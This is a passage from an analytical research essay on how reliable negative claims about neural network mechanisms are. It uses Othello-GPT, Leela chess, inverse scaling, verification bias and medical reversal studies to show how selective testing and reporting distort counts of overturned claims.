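Researchers may also be unable to access the network. An internal search requires the weights, which the developers of many leading models keep private, and companies retire old models. Often nobody can tell which network a claim was about. Iacono examined 40 studies of generative AI that appeared between July 2025 and July 2026, and only seven identified the exact version tested. The others used names such as "ChatGPT", which can refer to different models from one month to the next. Gringras and Salahshoor could extract full text from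 about a quarter of their papers, and only 18.4% of these gave the dates of their tests.

There is also little reward for checking these claims. Developers have good reason to repeat an old success with each new model, but Bowman (2021) points out in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* that they have little reason to retest old failures. In Iacono's collection, three of the 40 studies clearly repeated some of their tests on a successor model. Searching for a mechanism takes far more work than rerunning a test, and a search that finds nothing may never be published.

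So the share of negative claims that nobody has tested is unknown. Iacono's figure of three in 40 can't be used to estimate it, because Iacono chose the studies by hand for variety and looked only at what each study did itself, not at what others did later. Most of those studies also concern behavior, and rerunning them on a newer model would not test what the older one contained. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) audits ten papers, which is the closest thing to a count for internal claims, but it examines how the papers support their causal claims, not whether the claims survived. Given these obstacles, I would guess that most negative claims about internals are untested.

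Recording new claims would be easier than reconstructing old ones. In a passage quoted by Willison (2024), the business professor Ethan Mollick recommends keeping an "impossibility list" of things that AI can almost do, and trying them again whenever a model is updated. Because the list is written before the outcomes are known, it avoids the main problem with remembered cases. But it only works for behavior, and it favors limits that are about to be overcome, since Mollick suggests including only near misses.

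### Old failures cited as current ones

Bowman argued in a 2022 paper that researchers often understate what current systems can do. Its main example is a 2017 study by Jia and Liang, who altered the passages in a reading test in ways that fooled the best networks of the time but not people. The strongest system they studied scored 81 out of 100 on the original test and 39 on the harder of two altered versions. By 2019, a network called XLNet scored 89 and 69. Yet a prominent 2020 paper cited the 2017 result as evidence about "current deep learning systems".

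By the rules above, these are two claims. Jia and Liang's finding about the networks of 2017 still stands. The later claim about current systems is broader and had much weaker support. The weakness had shrunk, but XLNet still lost 20 points on the altered passages.

Slow research adds to the problem. Bowman randomly sampled ten papers from the analysis track of a 2021 conference. None studied a model released after the summer of 2019, and five studied only BERT, from 2018. The typical delay between a model's release and the paper about its limitations was almost three years. The delay matters because newer models can behave very differently. On one small test of common sense, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while its close relative DeBERTa got 96% right.

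Bowman also describes two ways a sound result can turn into a misleading claim. Bender and Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning. Bowman finds this convincing if meaning is defined as a relation between language and the world outside it. But we can't predict from the argument how well a model will translate or answer questions, and some papers cite it as if we could. One even used it to motivate a new training technique, though the model would still learn only from text. The second way involves test questions that researchers select because a particular model gets them wrong. Any model that makes mistakes can score zero on a test built from those mistakes, so a low score is little evidence of what the model can or can't do.

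Bowman presented much of this as an overreaction to hype. One reply is that academics understate existing work in every field, even those without hype, because they want older methods to look bad next to their own, need a problem for their new method to solve, and copy citations without checking them. Bowman largely agreed but said that a growing share of language research analyzes models instead of proposing new ones, so the first two incentives apply less clearly there.

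The ordinary explanation seems to fit several of the examples better, since announcing a new system that solves the problem would be an odd way to fight hype. It is also a reason to record what kind of paper each claim comes from. If authors exaggerate limitations to promote their methods, the brief remarks that Kostikova and colleagues rated 2 should fail more often than the conclusions of papers that set out to study a limitation, but nobody has checked whether they do.

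More recent data suggest that the habit Bowman described is still common. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts in their collection draw conclusions about AI in general instead of the models tested, and that the odds of this rise by about 23% per year. At the time of testing, the typical paper's best model trailed the leading available model by about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 on their index of overall ability. They had to estimate most of the test dates, however, and the gap was only a third as large among the 746 papers in the analysis that stated one. In medicine, according to *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026), the newest model named in a study was on average about a year and a half old by mid-2026.

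Gringras and Salahshoor also tested whether papers with negative conclusions used weaker models than papers with positive ones, and found no sign of it. The models in the negative papers scored 0.29 points higher, a difference that could easily be zero. So weak models probably don't explain why some papers reach negative conclusions. Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any tests, so we can't tell from their data how many of the negative conclusions would still hold for a current model.

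### The same cases under two readings

A claim's classification can depend more on the chosen scope than on the evidence. The table below applies the rules to eleven cases from the previous three sections. The narrow reading denies as little as the claim or experiment reasonably allows, and the broad reading is what someone might take from a headline or citation. "Open" covers claims that are disputed or that no sensitive search has tested. A proof counts as confirmation. The table lists a claim as confirmed if it still holds for the original network, even if a later network has the mechanism.

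| Case | Narrow reading | Verdict | Broad reading | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Othello, surface statistics | Othello-GPT chooses moves without a model of the board | overturned | No sequence predictor models what produced its data | overturned |
| Othello, linear code | Othello-GPT has no linear code for black and white | confirmed | It has no linear code for the board | overturned |
| Chess, look-ahead | Leela does not look ahead in hard puzzles | overturned | No chess network looks ahead without a search program | overturned |
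| Chess, missed puzzles | Leela does not represent the winning line in puzzles it gets wrong | overturned | No network represents an answer that it fails to give | overturned |
| Chess, opponent's reply | Leela does not use the reply directly | open | Leela does not encode the reply | overturned |
| Planning | Qwen3-32B does not use a rhyme plan at the line break | confirmed | No language model plans | overturned |
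| Orbits | The original network does not generalize by Newton's law after brief fine-tuning | confirmed | No transformer trained on orbits can represent the force | overturned |
| Parity, one layer | A single-layer network cannot compute parity unless some feature depends on every input | confirmed | No neural network can compute parity | overturned |
| Parity, transformers | Under Hahn's assumptions, confidence fades on long strings | confirmed | No transformer can compute parity for every length | overturned |
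| Arithmetic | The models studied do not carry digits from column to column | confirmed | They have no systematic method | open |
| Two-step reasoning | The fine-tuned models do not combine two invented facts from separate documents without written steps | confirmed | Language models cannot take two steps without writing them out | overturned |

Under the narrow reading, 3 of the 11 claims are overturned (27%), compared with 10 under the broad reading (91%). The evidence is the same, but only three cases have the same verdict in both columns. This is an illustration from a hand-picked set, so neither percentage estimates how often negative claims fail.

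The claimants did not all intend their claims to be read the same way. Vafa and colleagues explicitly avoided the broad claim about orbits, while Li and colleagues did conclude that Othello-GPT had no linear code for the board. If we judge each claim by what its claimant most plainly asserted, 6 of 11 (55%) were overturned: the two about Othello, the first two about chess, and those about planning and two-step reasoning. Some of these choices are debatable. For example, a coder who saw only Hahn's abstract would probably count that claim as overturned too, for a total of 7, which is a problem for any count based on abstracts.

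No case in the table is about a claim that everyone ignored. Even the one about the opponent's reply rests on a search.

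## How does selection distort the count, and can it be corrected?

A negative claim, that a network lacks some mechanism, gets a recorded verdict only if someone looks for the mechanism and reports the result. People are more likely to do this for some claims than for others, so the share of recorded verdicts that overturn a claim can differ greatly from the share of all negative claims that are false. Some of these selection effects make negative claims look less reliable than they are, and others hide false ones.

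### Effects that inflate the share of reversals

One sound discovery can overturn a negative claim, but a failed search usually leaves the question open. Nanda and colleagues ended the argument over a linear board code in Othello-GPT with a single set of results. Cruz's failure to find a direct role for the opponent's reply in Leela did not settle the question, because the method could easily have missed one. Anyone who counts only settled cases will therefore include nearly every reversal and leave out many failed searches. Repeated searches also make a false discovery more likely. If each search of a network that lacks a mechanism had a 5% chance of wrongly finding it, ten independent searches would have about a 40% chance of producing at least one false discovery.

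Researchers also choose which claims to test. Searching inside a network can take months, and few people will spend that long on a claim they expect to confirm. Jenner began the chess project fairly sure that Leela had to do something like search. If such hunches are better than chance, researchers test false claims more often than true ones. There are exceptions, such as the Anthropic team that expected to find no rhyme planning in Claude.

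A similar problem in medicine, called verification bias, arises because doctors mostly order the definitive test for patients who already look ill. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an invented example with 500 patients. Doctors biopsy 75 of the 100 patients with abnormal scans and find disease in 50. They biopsy 40 of the 400 patients with normal scans and find disease in 5. Among the patients biopsied, 48% are ill (55 of 115). But applying each group's rate to the whole group gives about 67 ill patients with abnormal scans and 50 with normal ones, or 23% of the 500. Like patients with abnormal scans, negative claims that look doubtful are overrepresented in a count of those tested.

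A team that searches for a mechanism and finds it can publish the discovery, but a team that finds nothing has to persuade reviewers that the mechanism is missing and that the search wasn't just too weak to find it. Many such teams presumably never publish.

The last effect is on what people remember. In 1973 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. In one of their experiments, people heard a list of 39 names, such as 19 famous women and 20 less famous men, and about four in five wrongly judged the famous group to be larger. Reversals about Othello and rhyming poems are similarly easy to recall, while few people could name a failed search. Retelling can also make one line of failures sound like several.

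### Effects that hide false claims

False claims that nobody tests are never counted as reversals. Larger language models seem more likely to plan, but the largest are mostly proprietary, so outsiders can't search them for a planning mechanism. A false claim that a leading model doesn't plan may therefore be harder to test than a true claim about a small open model, which reverses the usual pattern of obscure claims going untested.

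Weak searches also miss mechanisms, as the linear probes for black and white discs did in Othello-GPT. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* warns of a similar weakness in sparse autoencoders, called "absorption", in which a feature that seems to represent a concept fails to activate in some cases where it should. Someone relying on that feature could conclude that the network ignores the concept in those cases.

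Null results can be artifacts in other parts of machine learning too. *A Controlled, Internally Audited Negative Result* (2026) describes tests of a deepfake detector with special components for analyzing image frequencies. The detector at first seemed worse than the alternative, but the gap disappeared when the researchers changed how they trained it. The special components still gave no detectable benefit once the training matched.

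Some refutations also go unpublished. Machine-learning conferences have no official process for correcting accepted papers, according to Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*. *Position* mentions a researcher who found that a new training method had beaten only a badly tuned competitor. The researcher posted this on Twitter but never wrote a paper, believing that the field would not value one. In another case, a published critique received 2% as many citations as the paper it criticized.

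However, these examples mostly concern refutations of positive claims, where a critic reports that something doesn't work. Someone who refutes a negative claim has to find a mechanism, and can publish it as a discovery without mentioning the claim. Reversals of negative claims are therefore probably easier to publish than most refutations, though a coder may have to work out which claims a discovery contradicts.

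### A model with 100 claims

A small model with invented numbers shows how these effects combine. Suppose researchers have made 100 negative claims, 20 of them false. They test each false claim with probability 0.6 and each true one with probability 0.2. A test finds an existing mechanism with probability 0.8 and never finds one that isn't there. Reversals enter the record with probability 0.95 and failed searches with probability 0.25. The table gives the average result.

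| | Claims | Tested | Mechanism found | Nothing found | Recorded reversals | Recorded failed searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 20 | 12 | 9.6 | 2.4 | 9.12 | 0.6 |
| True claims | 80 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 0 | 4 |
| All | 100 | 28 | 9.6 | 18.4 | 9.12 | 4.6 |

The true reversal rate is 20%, but about 66% of the recorded verdicts are reversals (9.12 of 13.72), so someone who reads only the record would conclude that most negative claims fail. Dividing the recorded reversals by all 100 claims gives about 9%, which would lead a reader to conclude that negative claims rarely fail.

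For the general case, let $f$ be the share of claims that are false. Let $a$ be the probability that researchers test a false claim, $b$ the probability that they test a true one, and $s$ the sensitivity of a test. Let $r$ and $q$ be the probabilities that a reversal and a failed search enter the record. A claim is a recorded reversal if it is false and researchers test it, find the mechanism and report it, which has probability $f a s r$. A recorded failed search can come from a false claim whose mechanism the test missed, with probability $f a (1-s) q$, or from a true claim, with probability $(1-f)\, b\, q$. The share of recorded verdicts that are reversals is therefore

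$$\frac{f a s r}{f a s r + q\left[f a (1-s) + (1-f)\, b\right]}.$$

If researchers tested false and true claims equally often, never missed a mechanism and reported every result, the share of claims overturned would be 20%. Testing false claims three times as often as true ones raises it to 43%, and missing a fifth of the mechanisms then lowers it to 34%. Selective reporting has the largest effect in this example. Leaving out three quarters of the failed searches but hardly any reversals raises the share from 34% to 66%.

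Even when reversals dominate the record, more than half of all false claims may never appear as reversals. Of the 20 false claims here, researchers never test 8, test 2.4 without detecting the error, and detect the error in about 0.5 but don't record it.

The true rate doesn't always lie between the two figures. The lower one, $f a s r$, cannot exceed $f$ as long as no reversal is mistaken. But the share of recorded verdicts can fall below $f$ if searches are weak and selection is slight. With equal testing and reporting, the formula reduces to $f s$, which is 16% here.

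The formula can also be solved for $f$, so in principle anyone who knew the other quantities could recover the true rate from the record. The record alone isn't enough, because the answer depends heavily on those quantities. Suppose 66% of the record is reversals, as above, and tests again have a sensitivity of 0.8. If there is no selection in testing or reporting, 83% of the claims must be false. If researchers test only a tenth of true claims and report only a tenth of failed searches, with the other numbers unchanged, the same record implies that about 4% are false.

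### How many null results are missing?

For drug trials, researchers can compare reporting rates directly, because US regulators keep a list of registered trials, published or not. Nissen, Magidson and colleagues (2016), in *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts*, cite an analysis of 74 antidepressant trials. Of the 38 with positive results, 37 were published as positive. Of the 24 with negative results, only 3 were published as negative, and another 5 were published in a way that made them look positive. If the model used those rates (97% for reversals and 12.5% for failed searches), the share of reversals in the record would rise from 66% to 80%.

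Nobody keeps such a list for machine learning, where the evidence is indirect. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025) write in *Reproducibility*, without giving a count, that AI researchers seldom publish negative results. A plausible reason, given by Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024) in *Position*, is that reviewers often judge new methods mainly by how well they perform on selected problems.

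The most careful count comes from a field far from interpretability. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, reviewed attempts to use neural networks to solve the equations of fluid flow faster than standard numerical methods. Of the 82 papers they found that compared speeds, 76 claimed the network was faster and 4 claimed it was slower. In a separate random sample, 232 abstracts reported a positive or negative result. Of these, 12 reported both and none reported only negative results.

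Of the 76 papers in which the network won, 60 had compared it with a weak baseline, such as a slow method or one set to be needlessly precise, so the wins may not mean that the networks are very good. McGreivy and Hakim repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, and the network lost in seven.

They also compared the 76 winning papers with 60 papers on a type of network that specialists know to be slower than standard methods. The speed comparison appeared in the abstracts of 80% of the winning papers but only 8% of the others, and 88% of the others omitted it entirely. This contrast is somewhat exaggerated, because only papers that compared speeds could enter the first group. The second group still shows that many researchers leave out an unfavorable comparison when they aren't required to make it.

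Psychology offers a more direct comparison through registered reports, which journals agree to publish before anyone knows the results. Lee (2026), in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, cites a study in which 96% of ordinary psychology papers reported positive results, compared with 44% of registered reports. Researchers may choose registered reports for riskier ideas, so missing null results may not explain the whole gap.

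Lee also divides null results into three groups: those caused by a faulty method, those where a sound study found nothing, and those where no one can tell which happened. Most failed searches for mechanisms inside networks belong in the third group, since researchers rarely know how sensitive their search was. That makes these results harder to publish and, once published, harder to count as confirmations.

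Some interpretability results that never become papers can still be found. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* describes negative results and failed replications scattered across blog posts, Twitter threads, Discord servers and private messages, where researchers get little credit for them. A count that covered the public sources would include more failed searches than a count of conference papers, but it would still miss those shared only in private.

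Reporting habits can also change with opinion. Nissen and colleagues point out that a negative result becomes more interesting once most people believe the opposite. Something like this may have happened with rhyme planning. Before Anthropic published its study of Claude, a report that a small model had no rhyme plan at the line break would have surprised few people. Afterwards, Jacopin and others could present the same finding as a limit on a famous result. The probability $q$ may therefore be low for an ordinary failed search and much higher for one that follows a well-known discovery.

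Two models of science differ on whether unpublished negative results do harm. In the one by Nissen and colleagues, readers judge a hypothesis by its published results without allowing for the missing ones. With one plausible set of error rates, they usually accept a false hypothesis unless negative results are at least a fifth as likely to be published as positive ones. McElreath and Smaldino (2015), in *Replication, Communication, and the Population Dynamics of Scientific Discovery*, find that suppressing negative results about new hypotheses often helps. In their model, researchers replicate only published hypotheses, so suppressing early negative results keeps many false hypotheses out of the pool for replication. Suppressing failed replications does harm in their model too.

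Whichever model is closer to the truth, estimating how many hypotheses are bad is a different task from sorting the good from the bad. Early failures belong in the estimate's denominator, so leaving them out distorts the estimate, even if it helps science in other ways.

### The null result gap

In June 2026 Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, proposed a measure of this problem, out of concern that AI systems trained on published papers will learn that most experiments succeed. Let $L$ be the published literature, $T$ the set of hypotheses that are true or replicate successfully, and $C(h) = 1$ the event that the literature presents hypothesis $h$ as successful. The null result gap is

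$$\Delta = \Pr[C(h)=1 \mid h \in L] - \Pr[h \in T \mid h \in L].$$

Chauhan assumes that 92% of hypotheses in the psychology literature are reported as successful. A large project replicated about 36 of 100 studies, so the gap between reported and replicated success is 0.56. The gap is about 0.60 for drug discovery and 0.35 for cancer biology. Chauhan describes all three figures as order-of-magnitude estimates and chose these fields because their replication records are unusually well documented. There is no estimate for AI research.

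The gap is also narrower than its name suggests, because it covers only published hypotheses. It compares the share presented as successful with the share that are true, and ignores hypotheses that were never published. In the model above, suppose each hypothesis is that the mechanism exists. In the record, 66% of hypotheses are presented as successful and about 71% are true, because a few of the recorded failed searches missed a mechanism that exists. The gap is about −0.04, so by this measure the record slightly understates how often mechanisms exist. Yet the record makes negative claims look more than three times as likely to be false as they are. A small null result gap in interpretability would show that individual papers are reliable, but it wouldn't make the share of reversals a fair estimate.

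### What the unresolved claims allow

Instead of guessing the missing verdicts, we can ask what they could be. Rounding the model's record gives 9 claims overturned, 5 confirmed and 86 unresolved. If the recorded verdicts are right, at least 9 of the 100 claims are false. At most 95 are, which would happen if every unresolved claim were false. In general, with $R$ reversals and $U$ unresolved claims among $N$, the true rate satisfies

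$$\frac{R}{N} \le f \le \frac{R+U}{N}.$$

The width of the interval is $U/N$, the unresolved share. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) calls such limits worst-case bounds and describes them as free of assumptions. Here, however, they depend on the verdicts being right. If confirmations could be wrong, the upper bound would rise to 100%. In the model, about one in eight confirmations is wrong.

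Collecting more claims of the same kind would not narrow the interval. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, distinguishes the imprecision of a small sample, which shrinks as the sample grows, from gaps in what the data can reveal, which do not. Ten thousand claims with 86% unresolved would give the same interval as 100.

An interval from 9% to 95% rules out very little, and intervals this wide have long frustrated statisticians. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), William Cochran used worst-case bounds for missing survey answers in 1953 but gave them up because the results were often very conservative. Manski replies that a narrower answer is only as good as the assumptions that produced it, and that researchers are tempted to assume more than they can defend because others reward definite conclusions.

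If unresolved claims are no more likely to be false than resolved ones, the upper bound falls to the share of resolved claims that were overturned, 9 of 14, and the interval becomes 9% to 64%. That assumption is reasonable if researchers are more likely to test doubtful claims and reversals are easier to publish than confirmations. It could fail for claims about proprietary models, where the most likely mechanisms are the hardest to look for.

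Epidemiologists faced almost the same problem early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when doctors tested few people, mostly those with symptoms, and the tests missed some infections. In *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, Manski and Molinari (2020) combined test data with assumptions about untested people and test accuracy, and concluded that true infection rates might be much higher than reported.

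Stoye (2020), in *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests*, used different assumptions and derived a formula that also fits negative claims. Let $\tau$ be the share of claims that researchers have tested and $\gamma$ the share of tests that found a mechanism. Let $\kappa$ measure how strongly testing favors false claims, as the odds that researchers test a false claim divided by the odds that they test a true one. If no test finds a mechanism that isn't there, the share of false claims is

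$$f = \frac{\gamma}{s} \cdot \frac{s + (\kappa - 1)\,\tau\,(s-\gamma)}{\kappa\,(s-\gamma) + \gamma}.$$

In the model, $\tau = 0.28$, $\gamma = 9.6/28 \approx 0.343$ and $s = 0.8$. The odds of testing are $0.6/0.4 = 1.5$ for a false claim and $0.2/0.8 = 0.25$ for a true one, and their ratio is $\kappa = 6$. With these values, the formula gives exactly 20%.

Nobody knows $\kappa$ for real claims, but the formula is still useful if we know only whether $\kappa$ is above or below 1. If researchers are at least as likely to test a false claim as a true one, $\kappa$ is at least 1, and the true rate lies between 12% and 43%. If we also know only that sensitivity is between 0.5 and 1, the range widens to 10% to 69%.

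This is a large improvement on 9% to 95%, but the formula requires the results of all 28 tests, including the half that never entered the record. Someone would have to ask research groups what they had looked for and not found.

Manski and Molinari assumed that between 60% and 90% of negative test results were correct. Stoye objects that this assumes much of the answer, because if at least a tenth of negative results are wrong, some of the people tested must be infected whatever the data show. Similarly, if a researcher assumed that 10% to 40% of failed searches had missed a mechanism, at least 10% of the tested claims would have to be false, even if no search had ever found anything. Starting from sensitivity is better, because researchers can measure it by searching networks known to contain the mechanism.

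Another correction, the one used for biopsies, would group claims by how doubtful they looked when made and apply each group's overturn rate to its untested claims. It assumes that nothing else about a claim affects both whether people test it and whether it is false. It is also unstable when researchers have tested few of the claims that looked sound. In Cronin and Vickers's example, 40 patients had biopsies despite normal scans. If two of them are ill, the corrected estimate is that the scan detects 77% of real disease, but if only one is, the estimate rises to 87%. They also simulated screening studies of 5,000 patients in which doctors had examined a tenth. After correction, these were about as precise as a study of 100 patients who were all examined. A sample of negative claims would probably be smaller, with even fewer tests of the claims that everyone believes.

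### Claims that have not had time to fail

Older claims have had more time to fail. In the list compiled by Kostikova and colleagues, the oldest claims have had about three years more than the newest. A simple count ignores this difference and treats recent claims that haven't yet failed as if they never will.

Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to estimate how long patients live after a treatment, can correct for this. Suppose that we follow ten negative claims. Researchers overturn one in year 1, one in year 2 and one in year 4. We last observe two others in year 3, perhaps because a company retired the models they were about, and we follow the remaining five to the end of year 5. The Kaplan–Meier estimator multiplies together the shares of claims that survive each reversal:

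$$S(t) = \prod_{t_i \le t}\left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right),$$

where $d_i$ is the number of claims overturned at time $t_i$ and $n_i$ is the number still under observation just before then.

| Year | Still under observation | Overturned | Estimated share surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 9/10 = 0.90 |
| 2 | 9 | 1 | 0.90 × 8/9 = 0.80 |
| 4 | 6 | 1 | 0.80 × 5/6 ≈ 0.67 |

The estimated share of claims overturned within five years is 33%, compared with a raw count of 3 in 10, or 30%. The difference comes from two claims that were lost to follow-up. The raw count includes both as survivors, while the estimator assigns them the same year-4 risk as the six claims still under observation.

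That assumption fails if the claims that drop out differ from the rest. People may have stopped following the two claims because they had come to seem obviously right. If both would have survived, the true figure is 30%. Or the models may have been among the most capable of their time, and both claims would have been overturned if researchers had kept access. The true figure would then be 50%. We can't tell from the data which explanation is right, and the possible error would be much larger if many claims dropped out.

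A more basic problem is that a claim can be overturned only if someone tests it, whereas a patient can die whether or not a researcher is watching. If most negative claims go untested, as seems likely, a survival curve would count years without tests as years of survival, and it would fall slowly even if most of the claims were false.

This would also distort comparisons between types of claims. Suppose general arguments attract ten times as many searches as claims based on a failed internal search. The survival curve for general arguments would fall faster even if both groups had the same share of false claims, and the log-rank test, the usual test for comparing survival curves, could show a significant difference. Measuring a claim's age in serious searches instead of years would help, but that again requires a record of the searches that found nothing.

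### Testing some claims at random

Medical researchers can avoid much of the guesswork by choosing whom to test. *Operational performance of the 2023 World Heart Federation screening criteria*, a 2026 study of rheumatic heart disease, gave a full heart scan to every child who screened positive and to a random sample of those who screened negative. The sample let the researchers estimate how much disease the screening missed. They still had to fill in the other children's results statistically, but they knew why those results were missing.

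Researchers could do the same with the 86 unresolved claims. Suppose that they chose 30 at random, searched for each mechanism with a method that misses nothing, and overturned 4. The estimate for all 100 claims would be

$$\frac{9 + 86 \times \frac{4}{30}}{100} \approx 20\%,$$

with a 95% confidence interval from about 14% to 35%. The interval without the random sample ran from 9% to 95%. Real searches would miss some mechanisms, so researchers would also have to measure their sensitivity and adjust the estimate upwards.

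## What rates appear when the sample is fixed in advance?

Researchers have counted how often several other kinds of claim fail, choosing cases by a rule instead of from memory. One count covers language models, two cover medical treatments, and one covers mammals that zoologists believed extinct.

### Tasks on which larger models did worse

Larger language models do better than smaller ones on most tasks. The Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest, offered up to $250,000 in prizes for exceptions. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports that 11 of the 99 submissions won. On the winning tasks, performance generally fell as models grew. The organizers also ran each task on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, so that entrants couldn't win by exploiting the quirks of one public model. Human checkers agreed with at least 98% of the official answers they sampled,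 so faulty answer keys don't explain the failures.

In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested whether this decline continued at larger scale, using PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters and about five times the training computation of any model in the contest. As size increased, performance kept falling on four tasks, fell and then rose on six, which they call U-shaped scaling, and rose throughout on one. The decline therefore did not continue on 7 of the 11 tasks, or 64%.

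Their tentative explanation is that these tasks contain a distractor task, an easier task that resembles the real one but leads to the wrong answer. In one winning entry, models must complete "A beagle is not a type of", with "dog" and "pigeon" as the options. Small models can't handle the format, so they guess. Medium-sized models identify beagles as dogs but miss the "not", so they choose "dog". A large enough model accounts for the "not" and chooses "pigeon".

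A little arithmetic shows how this produces a U shape. Suppose a model does the real task on a share $t$ of two-choice questions, does the distractor task on a share $d$, and guesses on the rest. Its accuracy is

$$t + \frac{1 - t - d}{2} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{t - d}{2}.$$

A small model with $t = d = 0$ scores 50%, a medium-sized one with $t = 0.1$ and $d = 0.6$ scores 25%, and a large one with $t = 0.7$ and $d = 0.2$ scores 75%. So a score well below 50% suggests that the model has learned something, even if it is the wrong thing. But a model with $t = d = 0.4$ would score 50%, the same as one that only guesses, although it can do the real task on 40% of the questions.

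An upturn doesn't mean that a task is solved, either. McKenzie and colleagues object that on three of the six U-shaped tasks, the larger PaLM models still did worse than the small ones. The largest PaLM model also did worse than the smallest on a fourth, which tests a simple logical inference. If we count a task as reversed only when the largest model beats the smallest, at most 3 of the 11 tasks (27%) qualify. Wei and colleagues similarly warn that even the best model was near chance on the questions with "not".

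The result also depended on the prompt. When Wei and colleagues added one solved example, the four tasks that had still been getting worse became U-shaped or flat. When the example included step-by-step reasoning, models of every size did almost perfectly on the logic task. But every correct answer in that task is "Yes", so the models may have copied the example's answer without following the logic. McKenzie and colleagues found that examples made performance worse on a task about rounding numbers.

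McKenzie and colleagues later received results for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, on five of the tasks. It was nearly perfect on the logic task and on one about algebra. It also did well at choosing which piece of information would help answer a question, a task on which larger PaLM models had still done worse. But on Memo Trap, which asks for a familiar saying with an unfamiliar ending, GPT-4 scored lower than every GPT-3 model, even though Wei and colleagues had counted this task as U-shaped. Models from 2025 and 2026 can do far harder reasoning, so GPT-4's failures may well be out of date.

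All of these claims are about behavior, and the results don't show whether the smaller models lacked a mechanism or had one that the distractor overrode. The models in the contest did get worse with size, so PaLM's results supersede the original findings without refuting them. They overturn only the prediction that still larger models would keep getting worse.

The 64% figure is not a general rate for limitations, either. The contest rewarded people for finding failures, and the seven reversals all come from one family of models. Even if the 11 tasks were a random sample, the plausible range for the rate would be about 35% to 85%.

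### Treatments that seemed to work

Medical researchers have counted reversals more carefully, but mostly for claims that a treatment has a benefit. Their rates therefore can't be applied to claims that something is absent, although their method of handling untested cases can.

*Contradicted and Initially Stronger Effects in Highly Cited Clinical Research* (Ioannidis, 2005) collected every clinical study of a treatment or preventive measure published in certain leading journals between 1990 and 2003 and cited more than 1,000 times by August 2004. Of the 49 studies, 45 reported that the treatment worked. Ioannidis then looked for other studies of the same question that were better controlled or had a similar or larger number of patients.

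Later research contradicted 7 of the 45 findings and replicated 20. For another 7, the benefit was weaker than first reported (usually no more than half the original reduction in risk), short-lived, or limited to certain settings. The other 11 findings remained largely unchallenged. The failure rate depends on what happens to those 11, and on whether a weaker effect counts as a failure.

| What counts as a failure | Share of all 45 | Share of the 34 retested | Share of all 45 if every unchallenged finding is false |
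|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicted | 7 (16%) | 7 (21%) | 18 (40%) |
| Contradicted or weaker | 14 (31%) | 14 (41%) | 25 (56%) |

The 41% rate leaves out the 11 unchallenged findings, which could bias it if they differ from the others. Ioannidis points out that some first results are so convincing that doctors consider it unethical to repeat the trial. If most of the 11 are like that, 41% is too high. Others may have gone unchallenged only because a large trial takes years, so their failures may not have come to light yet.

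Whether a claim counts as replicated can also depend on which study came first, as Ruhmkorff notes in *Global and Local Pessimistic Meta-Inductions*, which uses the 41% figure to argue about how far to trust new medical findings. If one study finds that a drug lowers cholesterol by 65% and the next finds 10%, the original claim counts as having failed, but if the 10% result comes first, the original claim counts as replicated.

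A study's design predicted whether later research would support its findings much better than its fame did. Five of the 6 studies that had not assigned patients to treatments at random were contradicted or had found effects that later proved weaker, compared with 9 of the 39 randomized trials. This gap may arise partly because researchers are quicker to challenge a famous study with a weak design. Those 9 randomized trials were also smaller, with a median of 624 patients compared with 2,165 for the other randomized trials.

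To see whether famous findings fail more often, Ioannidis matched each famous study with a less-cited one of the same design from the same journal and year. Others had retested 30 of the positive findings in this comparison group, and the retests contradicted 10 of them (33%) or found weaker effects. The rate for the famous studies was 41%, but the difference could easily be due to chance. However, only 4 of the 49 famous studies found no benefit, compared with 11 of the 49 less-cited ones.

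This sample was not completely fixed in advance, because citations were counted through 2004, after some of the refutations had appeared. A public dispute could have brought a study enough citations to put it on the list. But Ioannidis found no sign that the disputed trials had collected more citations than the others, either in their first three years or overall. The time available for retesting probably mattered more. Of the randomized trials published by 1995, 8 of 23 had been disputed, compared with 1 of 16 published later.

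In *A decade of reversal* (2013), Prasad and colleagues started from tests instead of claims. They reviewed all 2,044 original articles published in a leading medical journal from 2001 to 2010 and found 363 that tested an established practice. The practice was no better than a lesser treatment in 146 of these (40%) and better in 138 (38%). The other 79 must have been inconclusive. Excluding them raises the reversal rate to 51%, and if all 79 practices were also no better than a lesser treatment, the rate would be 62%.

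Researchers may test mostly doubtful practices, and journals may prefer results that call for a change, so the 40% rate can't be assumed to hold for everything doctors do. In the same ten years, this journal published 756 articles in which a new practice beat the old one and only 165 in which it did not. A finding that an old practice doesn't work also calls for a change, so it would appeal to journals for the same reason.

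Ioannidis listed the claims first and then looked for tests of them, so his sample included claims that no one had tested. A count that started from papers searching for mechanisms inside networks would leave out every untested claim.

### Mammals that zoologists thought were extinct

The claim that a species is extinct is negative, and a single living animal can refute it. Zoologists have usually declared a species extinct either because nobody had seen it for 50 years or because a thorough search had found nothing. In the first case, there may have been no search, so some of these declarations are like untested claims that a network lacks a mechanism.

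In *Correlates of rediscovery and the detectability of extinction in mammals* (2011), Diana Fisher and Simon Blomberg examined 187 mammal species reported as extinct or probably extinct since 1500. At least 67 of them (36%) had been rediscovered. Species that had declined from habitat loss were much more likely to be wrongly listed as extinct than those that had declined from hunting, disease or introduced predators, unless they lived only in a very small area.

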